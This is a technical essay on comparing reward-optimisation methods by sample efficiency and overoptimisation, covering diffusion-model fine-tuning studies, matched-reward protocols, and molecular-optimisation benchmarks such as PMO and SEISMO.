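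DDPO with 100 updates learned faster per query, but it overoptimised more. Zhang and colleagues found the overoptimisation by plotting a held-out reward against the optimised reward, rather than against queries. They trained on the aesthetic score and evaluated on ImageReward, then trained on each of HPSv2 and PickScore and evaluated on the other. In all three pairings, TDPO had a higher held-out score at a given training reward than DDPO or AlignProp, a method that uses the reward's gradient. It kept this advantage on eight animals absent from the training prompts.

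These results appear only as curves, and the listed settings contain a single random seed, so the size and reliability of the gaps are hard to judge. Two of the three pairings are also between HPSv2 and PickScore, which is a weak test for the reasons above. The images provide some independent support. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp's images were all in one painting style, and DDPO's were photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO's images varied more.

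A method that is more sample-efficient on the optimised reward can therefore reach the failure sooner. Suppose image quality peaks when the optimised reward reaches 7 and declines beyond that. A slow method reaches 7 after 50,000 queries and a fast one after 25,000. In a fixed-budget comparison at 50,000 queries, the fast method has the higher score and the worse images. If both had stopped at 7, their images would have been equally good and the fast method would have used half as many queries.

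That example assumes that both methods lose quality at the same rate as the reward rises. DDPO with 100 updates didn't fit this assumption, because its held-out score was lower even at the same training reward. If methods are compared using the same resources and one has a higher reward and less varied images, the cause may be the method itself or that its reward has risen further. Comparing the methods at the same reward rules out the second explanation.

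### A protocol for matched reward

The most careful comparison of this kind so far is *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, October 2026). Its baseline is RAM, a fine-tuning method that, like DiffusionNFT, adds new noise to finished images instead of training on the path that produced them. RAM penalises changes in the network's predicted velocity. A larger penalty strength, β, keeps the model closer to the original but can prevent it from reaching a high reward.

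Passaro and colleagues argue that this penalty acts on the sampling process, while the properties people care about belong to the set of images that comes out. Their method, DFR, adds a bonus that depends on this set. In the version called DFR-MMD, the bonus for an image x is:

bonus(x) = mean distance from x to the model's other images − mean distance from x to the original model's images

All the images are for the same prompt, and the distances between their compressed versions are raised to the power 1.75. The first term favours images that differ from one another, and the second penalises images unlike any the original model would make. DFR-DS rewards only differences between images, as measured by a model of visual similarity. DFR-FD penalises changes in the mean and spread of features from three image encoders. All three versions need only the value of the task reward, so they work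 with a black-box reward function.

The comparison uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two rewards, GenEval and the accuracy of text in images (OCR). It proceeds as follows:

1. Train every configuration of RAM and DFR three times with different random seeds, within 288 GPU hours for GenEval or 144 for OCR.
2. Every 10 training steps, measure the reward on the full set of test prompts.
3. Select the first checkpoint that reaches a threshold, which is 0.95 or 0.96 for GenEval and 0.96 for OCR. A configuration qualifies only if all three runs get there.
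4. Generate 64 images for each of 256 prompts, using the same 64 noise seeds for every model.
5. Measure drift and diversity separately for each prompt, and average the results.

Drift is the Fréchet distance between a model's 64 images and the original model's 64 images for the same prompt:

drift = ‖μ − μ₀‖² + tr(Σ + Σ₀ − 2(Σ₀^½ Σ Σ₀^½)^½)

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the image features, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are the same quantities for the original model. Passaro and colleagues compute it with two feature extractors, Inception-v3 and DINOv2. The values are much larger than ordinary FID scores and meaningful only in comparison with each other.

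Diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors of pairs of images. The vectors come from DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. Diversity is zero if all 64 images are identical. Measuring it within each prompt matters because a model that draws the same zebra every time and the same donut every time would still look varied across a mixed set of prompts.

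### The price of 0.95 on GenEval

The table shows results on GenEval's test prompts at a reward of 0.95, with drift measured in Inception-v3 features. The number of queries is calculated from 1,152 training images per step.

| Method | Steps to 0.95 | Reward queries | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 0.302 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 143 | 165,000 | 117.0 | 0.170 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 187 | 215,000 | 113.2 | 0.184 |
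| DFR-MMD | 183 | 211,000 | 111.2 | 0.200 |
| DFR-FD | 223 | 257,000 | 111.0 | 0.199 |
| DFR-DS | 197 | 227,000 | 114.6 | 0.218 |

RAM with β = 2 reaches the target reward in the fewest steps and queries, but of the five fine-tuned models, it also has the least varied images and has moved furthest from the original. DFR-MMD takes about 40% more training time than RAM with β = 2 to reach the same reward, partly because each of its steps takes 9% longer. Compared with RAM with β = 3, which preserves the original model better, DFR-MMD takes only 7% more time and gives 9% more diversity. Even DFR-DS loses more than a quarter of the original model's diversity.

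The speed ranking is more misleading on OCR. RAM reaches 0.96 in 67 steps with β = 2 and in 137 steps with β = 5. But the faster version has a drift of 219, compared with 137 for the slower one, and its diversity is 0.128, about half the original model's 0.258. Its ImageReward score also fell from 1.00 to 0.55, while the slower version's rose slightly to 1.04, so in this case checking a held-out reward would have revealed the problem.

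On GenEval, stopping a little earlier would not have prevented the loss of diversity, because most of the eventual loss came long before the reward reached 0.95. When Passaro and colleagues tracked RAM with β = 1 through training, ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 steps while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward scores one image at a time, so it doesn't measure how similar the 64 images for a prompt have become.

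Adding more rewards doesn't solve this problem either. The DiffusionNFT model trained on several rewards scores 1.48 on ImageReward here, but its diversity is only 0.102, slightly below the 0.109 of the version trained on GenEval alone.

### How well the protocol holds up

Passaro and colleagues select checkpoints on the test prompts and draw the prompts for measuring drift and diversity from the same list, which has 2,212 entries. If each image either passes or fails, a score of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.005, so the first checkpoint to reach a threshold may have done so by chance. This favours runs with erratic scores, which can reach a threshold on a temporary peak. Selecting checkpoints on separate validation prompts and then reporting the test reward would show how large this effect is. The step counts also omit the computation used for these checks, which add about 19% to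 the reward queries with one image per entry.

The 256 test prompts may also include repeats. The GenEval list is exactly four times as long as the benchmark, and the list for DrawBench, on which Passaro and colleagues also tested the models, has 1,000 entries, five times as many as the benchmark. Both lists therefore probably contain duplicates. If so, a random draw of 256 entries would include only about 215 different prompts for GenEval and 155 for DrawBench. Every model is tested on the same prompts, so this would make the results less precise without favouring any method.

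The comparison with older methods is weaker than the comparison with RAM, because each older method has only one checkpoint. Flow-GRPO's diversity is 0.155 and DiffusionNFT's is 0.109, both lower than RAM's. Passaro and colleagues tried several values of β for RAM but ran DiffusionNFT once, with its default settings. They also evaluated its GenEval-only version with a guidance scale of 4.5, although Zheng and colleagues designed the method to work without guidance. Stronger guidance usually makes images more alike, but it can't fully explain DiffusionNFT's low diversity, because the version trained on several rewards has equally low diversity without guidance.

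The rewards also don't always match exactly. The DiffusionNFT checkpoint scores 0.96 on GenEval instead of 0.95. The Reward Score Matching checkpoint scores 0.94, because the next one jumped to 0.97. Methods that learn quickly overshoot more between checks, so they need more frequent checks.

The choice of reward threshold affects which baselines are compared. At 0.95 on GenEval, DFR-MMD's diversity is 9% higher than that of the best version of RAM. At 0.96 the difference is 13%, mainly because RAM with β = 3 no longer qualifies and is replaced by the less diverse β = 2. On OCR, RAM qualifies with β = 2, 4 and 5 but not with 3 or 6, which suggests that qualifying depends partly on chance. The excluded version with β = 6 has an average reward of 0.95 and a drift of 121.7, almost the same as DFR-FD's 121.5. Whether DFR appears to reduce drift on OCR therefore depends on a difference of 0.01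 in reward. If the β = 6 version were included, DFR-FD's images would still be more diverse (0.213 versus 0.192).

With only three runs per configuration, some results are uncertain. Passaro and colleagues count a win when two means differ by more than the larger of the two standard deviations. By this rule, DFR-MMD beats RAM with β = 3 on diversity at 0.95, but the gap of 0.016 is only about 1.7 standard errors. DFR-FD's gap is almost as large but equals nearly four standard errors, because its three runs agree closely.

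The paper's largest claim, up to 29% more diversity, is for DFR-DS at a GenEval reward of 0.96. DFR-DS trains on one branch of DreamSim, and the reported diversity is measured with another. The two branches use different encoders, but DreamSim's developers trained both to predict human similarity judgements, so the branches may share errors, as two preference models can. DFR-MMD uses no image encoder in training, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the images are more varied.

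The original model scores 0.63 on GenEval, so a model that scores 0.95 has to produce different images, and the ideal amount of drift is above zero. Some of the original diversity also consists of mistakes, such as pictures with two, three or five cats when the prompt specified four. The diversity of the original model's correct images would be a useful reference, because it would show how much variety remains when only the errors are removed.

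### Withholding a "golden score"

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a held-out reward throughout training. The researchers introduce a reward model that scores compressed images without decoding them into pictures, and compare it with HPSv3. The model they optimise gives the proxy score, and PickScore, which they withhold from training, gives the "golden score".

In ReFL runs of 150 steps with 256 images each, the golden score rose together with the new proxy, and faster than in runs that optimised HPSv3. ReFL uses the reward's gradient. A longer experiment used a fast version of Flow-GRPO, which needs only the reward's value. In that experiment, the golden score stopped rising or fell late in training, while the proxy levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, after about 449,000 images, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none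 and drifting towards an anime style.

The short runs therefore provide little evidence of how the reward model behaves under sustained optimisation. The model also uses 71% less computation than HPSv3 to score an image, which makes long runs more practical and overoptimisation easier to reach.

"Golden" describes PickScore's role in the experiment, but PickScore is less accurate than either of the rewards it is used to evaluate. On four sets of human comparisons, it picks the preferred image in 69.5% of pairs on average, compared with 71.5% for the new reward model and 74.8% for HPSv3. PickScore can still be useful because the optimiser has not searched for its particular mistakes, but a small rise in its score does not prove that the images are better.

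### When the reward model falls behind the generator

A held-out reward can also become less useful as generators improve. *HPSv3++* argues that HPSv3 was trained on images from older models and has trouble ranking images from newer ones. During reinforcement learning, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for images generated from the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82. Methods such as Flow-GRPO learn from these differences in score, so smaller differences give them a weaker signal relative to the errors in the scores.

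The scores may also narrow because training makes the images more alike, in which case an accurate reward model should give them more similar scores. With the new reward model, also called HPSv3++, the standard deviation instead grows from 1.23 to 2.67. But its training rewards a wide spread, and it receives the stage of training as an input. Changing only that input, with the images held fixed, still increased the spread for SDXL images from 1.24 to 1.60. A wider spread is therefore not evidence that the model ranks images better.

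HPSv3++'s accuracy on human comparisons is better evidence. It picks the image people preferred in 76.3% of pairs on GenAI-Bench, against 70.8% for HPSv3. On the older ImageReward and PickScore test sets, its accuracy is 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points lower than HPSv3's. A reward model can gain accuracy on new generators while losing a little on old ones, so a held-out reward should suit the generator being tested.

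### Asking people

The paper also includes a test with human judges, comparing two copies of Qwen-Image trained with the same settings, one on HPSv3 and one on HPSv3++. For each of 100 prompts, 12 annotators saw an image from each copy and chose the better one. They preferred the copy trained on HPSv3++ in 77.5% of comparisons.

Twelve opinions about the same two images are not independent. Counting only the 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the result is still far above 50%. However, the researchers deliberately chose aggressive settings for Qwen-Image, which make reward hacking more likely with both rewards. They found the visual differences less obvious with milder settings. The test also leaves out the original Qwen-Image, so it can't show whether either kind of training improved the images.

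Like ImageReward, a human test of this kind doesn't measure diversity. Annotators who see one image per model and prompt can't tell whether a model makes nearly the same picture every time. They would need to see several images from each model side by side, ideally from checkpoints with the same reward.

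## Combining score and queries in one number: molecular optimisation

Chemists who design molecules by computer often combine the score and the number of queries in a single figure, the area under the curve of score against queries. They had reason to worry about queries early, because their reward usually comes from a slow simulation or a laboratory test. *SEISMO* (Krüger, Hunklinger et al., 2026) gives typical times for evaluating one molecule: minutes for a model that predicts how it binds to a protein, minutes to hours for a physics-based calculation, and days for a laboratory assay. At three minutes each, 10,000 evaluations would take about three weeks on one GPU.

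Even so, many papers did not report the number of queries. Gao, Fu and colleagues point out in *Sample Efficiency Matters* (2022) that this makes published scores hard to compare, because the number of molecules evaluated varies by orders of magnitude.

### The PMO benchmark

To make such comparisons possible, Gao and colleagues built PMO (practical molecular optimisation), which tests 25 methods on 23 tasks. Each task has an oracle (chemists' term for a reward function) that scores molecules from 0 to 1. Some oracles reward similarity to a known drug, others a particular molecular formula or predicted activity against a disease-related protein. They run in milliseconds and stand in for the slow oracles that chemists would use in practice. Most of the methods use genetic algorithms, Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning on text-like descriptions of molecules, whereas Schweiger and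 colleagues use a flow-matching generator in their molecule experiments.

Each method gets 10,000 oracle calls per task and five independent runs. The main measure is:

AUC top-10 = (1/N) Σ m(n), summed over n = 1 to N

Here N is 10,000 and m(n) is the mean score of the ten best molecules among the first n calls. Gao and colleagues chose ten because a chemist would take a few different candidates to the next stage. The area is the average height of the curve, which is the score a user would get on average if the search were equally likely to stop after any number of calls up to N.

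The benchmark ranks methods by the sum of their 23 areas. The top three are the same as in a ranking by final score, but several others move:

| Method | Rank by area | Rank by final score |
|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | 1 | 1 |
| Graph GA | 2 | 2 |
| GP BO | 4 | 5 |
| STONED | 5 | 7 |
| SMILES-LSTM-HC | 6 | 4 |
| SynNet | 8 | 11 |
| DoG-Gen | 9 | 6 |
| SELFIES-LSTM-HC | 14 | 9 |

SMILES-LSTM-HC, SELFIES-LSTM-HC and DoG-Gen all use hill climbing, which repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own best outputs, much as reward-weighted regression does for images. All three rank higher by final score than by area, so they get good results but need many calls. The rankings also depend on how many molecules are averaged. GA+D, a genetic algorithm, ranks 23rd by the area for the single best molecule but 14th for the best hundred.

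A sum over tasks doesn't show which tasks or runs produced a method's lead. REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method, leads Graph GA, a genetic algorithm, by 14.196 to 13.751. On the valsartan_smarts task, REINVENT's mean area is 0.178 with a standard deviation of 0.358, and Graph GA's is zero. REINVENT's figures are consistent with one run with an area of about 0.9 and four complete failures. That one run out of 115 would account for 40% of REINVENT's lead.

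The choice of N is also debatable. Gao and colleagues consider hundreds of calls realistic for laboratory experiments, but the first 500 calls make up only 5% of the average. They do report that almost none of the methods could solve even these simple tasks within hundreds of calls.

### When the curves cross

Suppose that method A's score rises linearly from 0 to 0.7 over 200 queries and then stays flat, while B's rises linearly to 0.9 over 1,000 queries and then stays flat. Over a budget of 1,000 queries, the areas are:

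A: (½ × 200 × 0.7 + 800 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.63

B: (½ × 1,000 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.45

The same calculation for 5,000 queries gives 0.686 for A and 0.81 for B.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Area, budget of 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Area, budget of 5,000 | 0.686 | 0.81 |
| Final score, either budget | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Queries to reach 0.6 | 171 | 667 |
| Queries to reach 0.8 | never | 889 |

The winner by area has changed, although both curves are the same. B's score overtakes A's after 778 queries, but its area overtakes A's only after 1,900. For any budget in between, B has the higher final score and A has the larger area.

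The measures rank A and B differently because they suit different users. Someone who will certainly use all 1,000 queries should judge by the final score and choose B. Someone who may have to stop at any moment should judge by the area and choose A. A is also the better choice for someone who needs a score of 0.6, but only B reaches 0.8. A single area can't serve all these users, and the choice of query budget may determine which method ranks first.

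### Fifty calls instead of 10,000

SEISMO is a search method built on a large language model, Claude Opus 4.5 in the main experiments. It proposes one molecule at a time, given a description of the task and the scores of all its earlier proposals. In some experiments it also receives an explanation of each score, such as which parts of the molecule raised or lowered it. Krüger and colleagues limit SEISMO to 50 oracle calls and measure the area mainly for the single best molecule instead of the best ten.

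The comparison on PMO, where SEISMO gets only the score as feedback, also includes areas calculated over 10,000 calls. In these calculations, the older methods keep searching, while SEISMO's best score stays fixed after 50 calls. The highest possible sum of the areas is 23.

| Method | Area over 50 calls | Area over 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| SEISMO | 18.12 | 18.95 |
| Language model without feedback | 16.43 | 17.66 |
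| SEISMO without task description | 8.50 | 10.44 |
| REINVENT | 7.06 | 14.74 |
| Graph GA | 7.04 | 14.38 |
| GP BO | 6.95 | 13.83 |

How SEISMO without a task description ranks against the three older methods depends on the number of calls. It beats all three over 50 calls but loses to all three over 10,000. Because SEISMO stopped after 50 calls, the loss doesn't show how well it would do if it used 10,000.

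The 50-call comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. With default settings, REINVENT scores 64 molecules before its first update, Graph GA 120 and GP BO (Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process) 340, so none of them had begun to optimise by the 50th call. Krüger and colleagues tried smaller batches on two other tasks and found no significant improvement.

Much of SEISMO's lead on PMO comes from the language model's prior knowledge. The task description may name the drug to rediscover or give the required molecular formula, which the older methods can't use. On six of the 23 tasks, SEISMO's area over 50 calls is 0.990 and its best score is 1.000, which is consistent with a perfect first proposal in every run. Solving a task before getting any feedback is sample-efficient, but it involves little search. Krüger and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation limits what these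 results can show. They also tested SEISMO on a protein with no known binding molecules, where it raised the predicted probability of binding to about 0.75 in 50 calls, around 0.20 higher than the older methods.

Some of the 50-call figures for the older methods look wrong. A curve that tracks the best score so far can't fall, so the area under it, averaged over the budget, can't fall as the budget grows. On the deco_hop task, however, Graph GA's area is 0.801 over 50 calls and 0.627 over 10,000, and GP BO's figures show a similar drop. The discrepancy is too small to affect SEISMO's lead, but the same check would work on any published areas under best-so-far curves.

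### The iso-quality budget and failed runs

Krüger and colleagues also measure how many calls the older methods need to match SEISMO, which they call the iso-quality budget. The task is to improve a molecule's drug-likeness while keeping it similar to a reference molecule. For each of 20 references, the target is the mean score that SEISMO reached in 50 calls. Each older method gets three runs per reference, with up to 10,000 calls per run.

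In 27% of these runs, the older method never reached the target. Krüger and colleagues average the calls over the successful runs only, which flatters methods that fail often. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a platform for benchmarking optimisation algorithms, use a measure that includes the failures:

expected running time = total queries in all runs / number of successful runs

This estimates how many queries a user would need if they restarted the method until it succeeded. For successful runs, the formula counts only the queries used to reach the target. The last column below applies the formula to the SEISMO results, counting 10,000 calls for each failed run.

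| Method | Successful runs | Mean calls, successful runs only | Expected running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph GA | 41 of 60 | 4,040 | 8,670 |
| GP BO | 44 of 60 | 4,154 | 7,790 |
| REINVENT | 46 of 60 | 4,453 | 7,500 |

Counting the failures reverses the order, making Graph GA the slowest and REINVENT the fastest. The new order is also uncertain, because a difference of five successes in 60 runs could easily be due to chance.

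SEISMO's advantage may also be smaller than it appears, because the target is the mean of its own three runs and perhaps half of those runs fell short of it. If half did, its expected running time would be up to 100 calls rather than 50, and the older methods would still need at least 75 times as many.

Expected running time is undefined if every run fails, and it is unreliable with few runs. Hansen and colleagues note that 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none. It also depends on when the researchers give up on a failing run. Pooling different problems also assumes that they are about equally hard. If Graph GA always fails on some reference molecules, restarting it on those molecules won't help.

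### Performance profiles and data profiles

An average over problems can also depend heavily on a few hard ones. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed showing the whole distribution instead. For problem p and method s, let t(p, s) be the cost of reaching the target. The performance ratio compares it with the cheapest method on that problem:

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / lowest t on problem p

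The performance profile is then:

ρ_s(τ) = share of problems on which r(p, s) ≤ τ

At τ = 1, the profile gives the share of problems on which the method was the most efficient. At very large τ, it gives the share that the method solved at all. A failed run counts as an infinite ratio, so the problem can stay in the comparison without an invented penalty. In one of Dolan and Moré's examples, the solver LOQO was fastest on 61% of problems, but SNOPT solved more of them, over 90%, when solvers were allowed more than 40 times the fastest solver's time on each problem.

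The profile depends on which methods are compared. Suppose A reaches the target in 100 queries on each of three prompts, B in 140, 800 and 800, and C in 500, 400 and 400. B is within a factor of 1.5 of the best method on one prompt and C on none, so B seems better than C. Without A, C is within that factor on two prompts and B on one, so C seems better. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) therefore recommends using the profile only to compare each method with the best one. Performance profiles also don't work for fixed-budget results, since every method then uses the same number of queries.

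Data profiles, which Moré and Wild proposed for optimisation without gradients, avoid the dependence on rivals:

d_s(k) = share of problems on which t(p, s) / (n_p + 1) ≤ k

n_p is the number of variables in the problem. Estimating a gradient from function values takes n_p + 1 evaluations, so k is the budget measured in gradient estimates. The starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 variables, so one unit of k would be 16,385 queries, about 40 times the whole budget of a trust-region search. For images, it makes more sense to leave out the division by n_p + 1 and plot the share of prompts that reach the target within q queries.

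Both profiles remain standard tools, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026). Both need a target, and changing the target can change the ranking. Neither shows how far a failed run fell short, so a near miss counts the same as no progress.

### Score-cost frontiers

A Pareto frontier of score against queries or running time contains every combination of method and setting that no other combination beats. One combination beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. In the example above, the frontier follows A up to 778 queries and B after that. Drawing a frontier requires neither a target nor a fixed budget, but several methods often remain on it. In the DrawBench comparison by Schweiger and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the frontier of ImageReward against running time includes trust-region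 search, zero-order search and random search. Random search is on the frontier only because it finished seven seconds before zero-order search. A frontier drawn from many settings also tends to favour lucky runs.

Which methods are on the frontier can depend on what the score is plotted against. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the KL divergence from the original model. By that measure, best-of-N is close to the theoretical limit, and reinforcement learning methods are well below it. If the measure were computation per answer, best-of-N would look much worse, because it generates N answers to deliver one.

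### What carries over to images

PMO can add up areas from different tasks because all its scores run from 0 to 1, whereas image rewards have no common scale. This matters little for a single reward, since adding a constant or changing the units affects every method's area in the same way and doesn't change the ranking. But a sum of areas for ImageReward and HPSv2 would depend almost entirely on ImageReward, because its scores vary far more.

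Fixed targets avoid this problem because they use only the order of the scores. Hansen and colleagues also describe a way to choose targets without knowing the scale, which is to run a reference algorithm and use the scores it reaches at set budgets. For images, best-of-N would be a natural reference. The target for each prompt could be the expected best score of 100 random images, and the result would be the share of prompts on which a method reaches its target within 100 queries. If rewards are roughly normal, random search would succeed on just under half of the prompts, which is the share other methods would need to beat. The drawback is that the results depend on the reference.

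This works better for inference-time search than for fine-tuning. In a search, every prompt is a separate problem, so DrawBench provides 200 problems. A fine-tuning run produces one curve for a whole set of prompts, and papers often test only a few rewards. With three rewards, for example, there are only three problems, so a profile can take only four values.

Overoptimisation is a more serious obstacle. PMO treats the oracle's score as the truth, although Gao and colleagues did exclude one popular oracle, penalised LogP, partly because adding carbon atoms keeps raising it. Rewarding small JPEG files creates a similar problem for images. With an imperfect reward, higher scores still increase the area after the images stop improving. Suppose that quality in the example above stops improving once the reward reaches 0.6. Capping both curves at 0.6 gives areas over 5,000 queries of 0.59 for A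 and 0.56 for B, so A wins at the budget where B had a clear lead. In practice, researchers rarely know where to put the cap. Fine-tuning curves can also fall, unlike a record of the best molecules so far, so researchers who report an area for fine-tuning have to specify whether it uses the current model or the best checkpoint.

An area also has an axis for only one resource. If each of A's queries takes 500 network passes and each of B's takes 50, A reaches 0.7 after 100,000 passes and B reaches 0.9 after 50,000. B is then ahead at every budget, and the curves no longer cross. One solution is to convert all resources into time or money. In the iso-quality experiment, a SEISMO run takes 335 seconds of language-model time, and Krüger and colleagues estimate that it saves time overall if an oracle call takes more than about 0.08 to 0.10 seconds. If a call took a millisecond, 4,000 calls would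 take four seconds, and SEISMO would be far slower despite making so few calls.

### What diffusion papers report

A brief literature search found no diffusion-alignment benchmark that ranks methods by the area under the curve, though one may exist. Papers tend to show the curves for readers to compare. *VARD* (2025), for example, bases its claim of sample efficiency on a steeper rise in reward per training sample, and *DiffExp* also argues from reward curves. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) plots frontiers, but between two rewards rather than between score and number of queries.

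Papers that use fixed targets are easier to find. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) reports the time each method takes to reach an aesthetic score of 7 or a PickScore of 22, and the quality of the images at that point. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, which introduced DFR, reports the number of training steps needed to reach a reward threshold, averaged over the random seeds that reach it. Leaving out failed seeds causes no bias in the main comparison, which requires every seed to succeed. The full tables also include configurations in which some seeds fail, and for these the average has the same flaw as the iso-quality budget. If two seeds reached the threshold after 150 steps each and a third ran for 400 without reaching it, the average would be 150 steps, but the expected running time would be 350.
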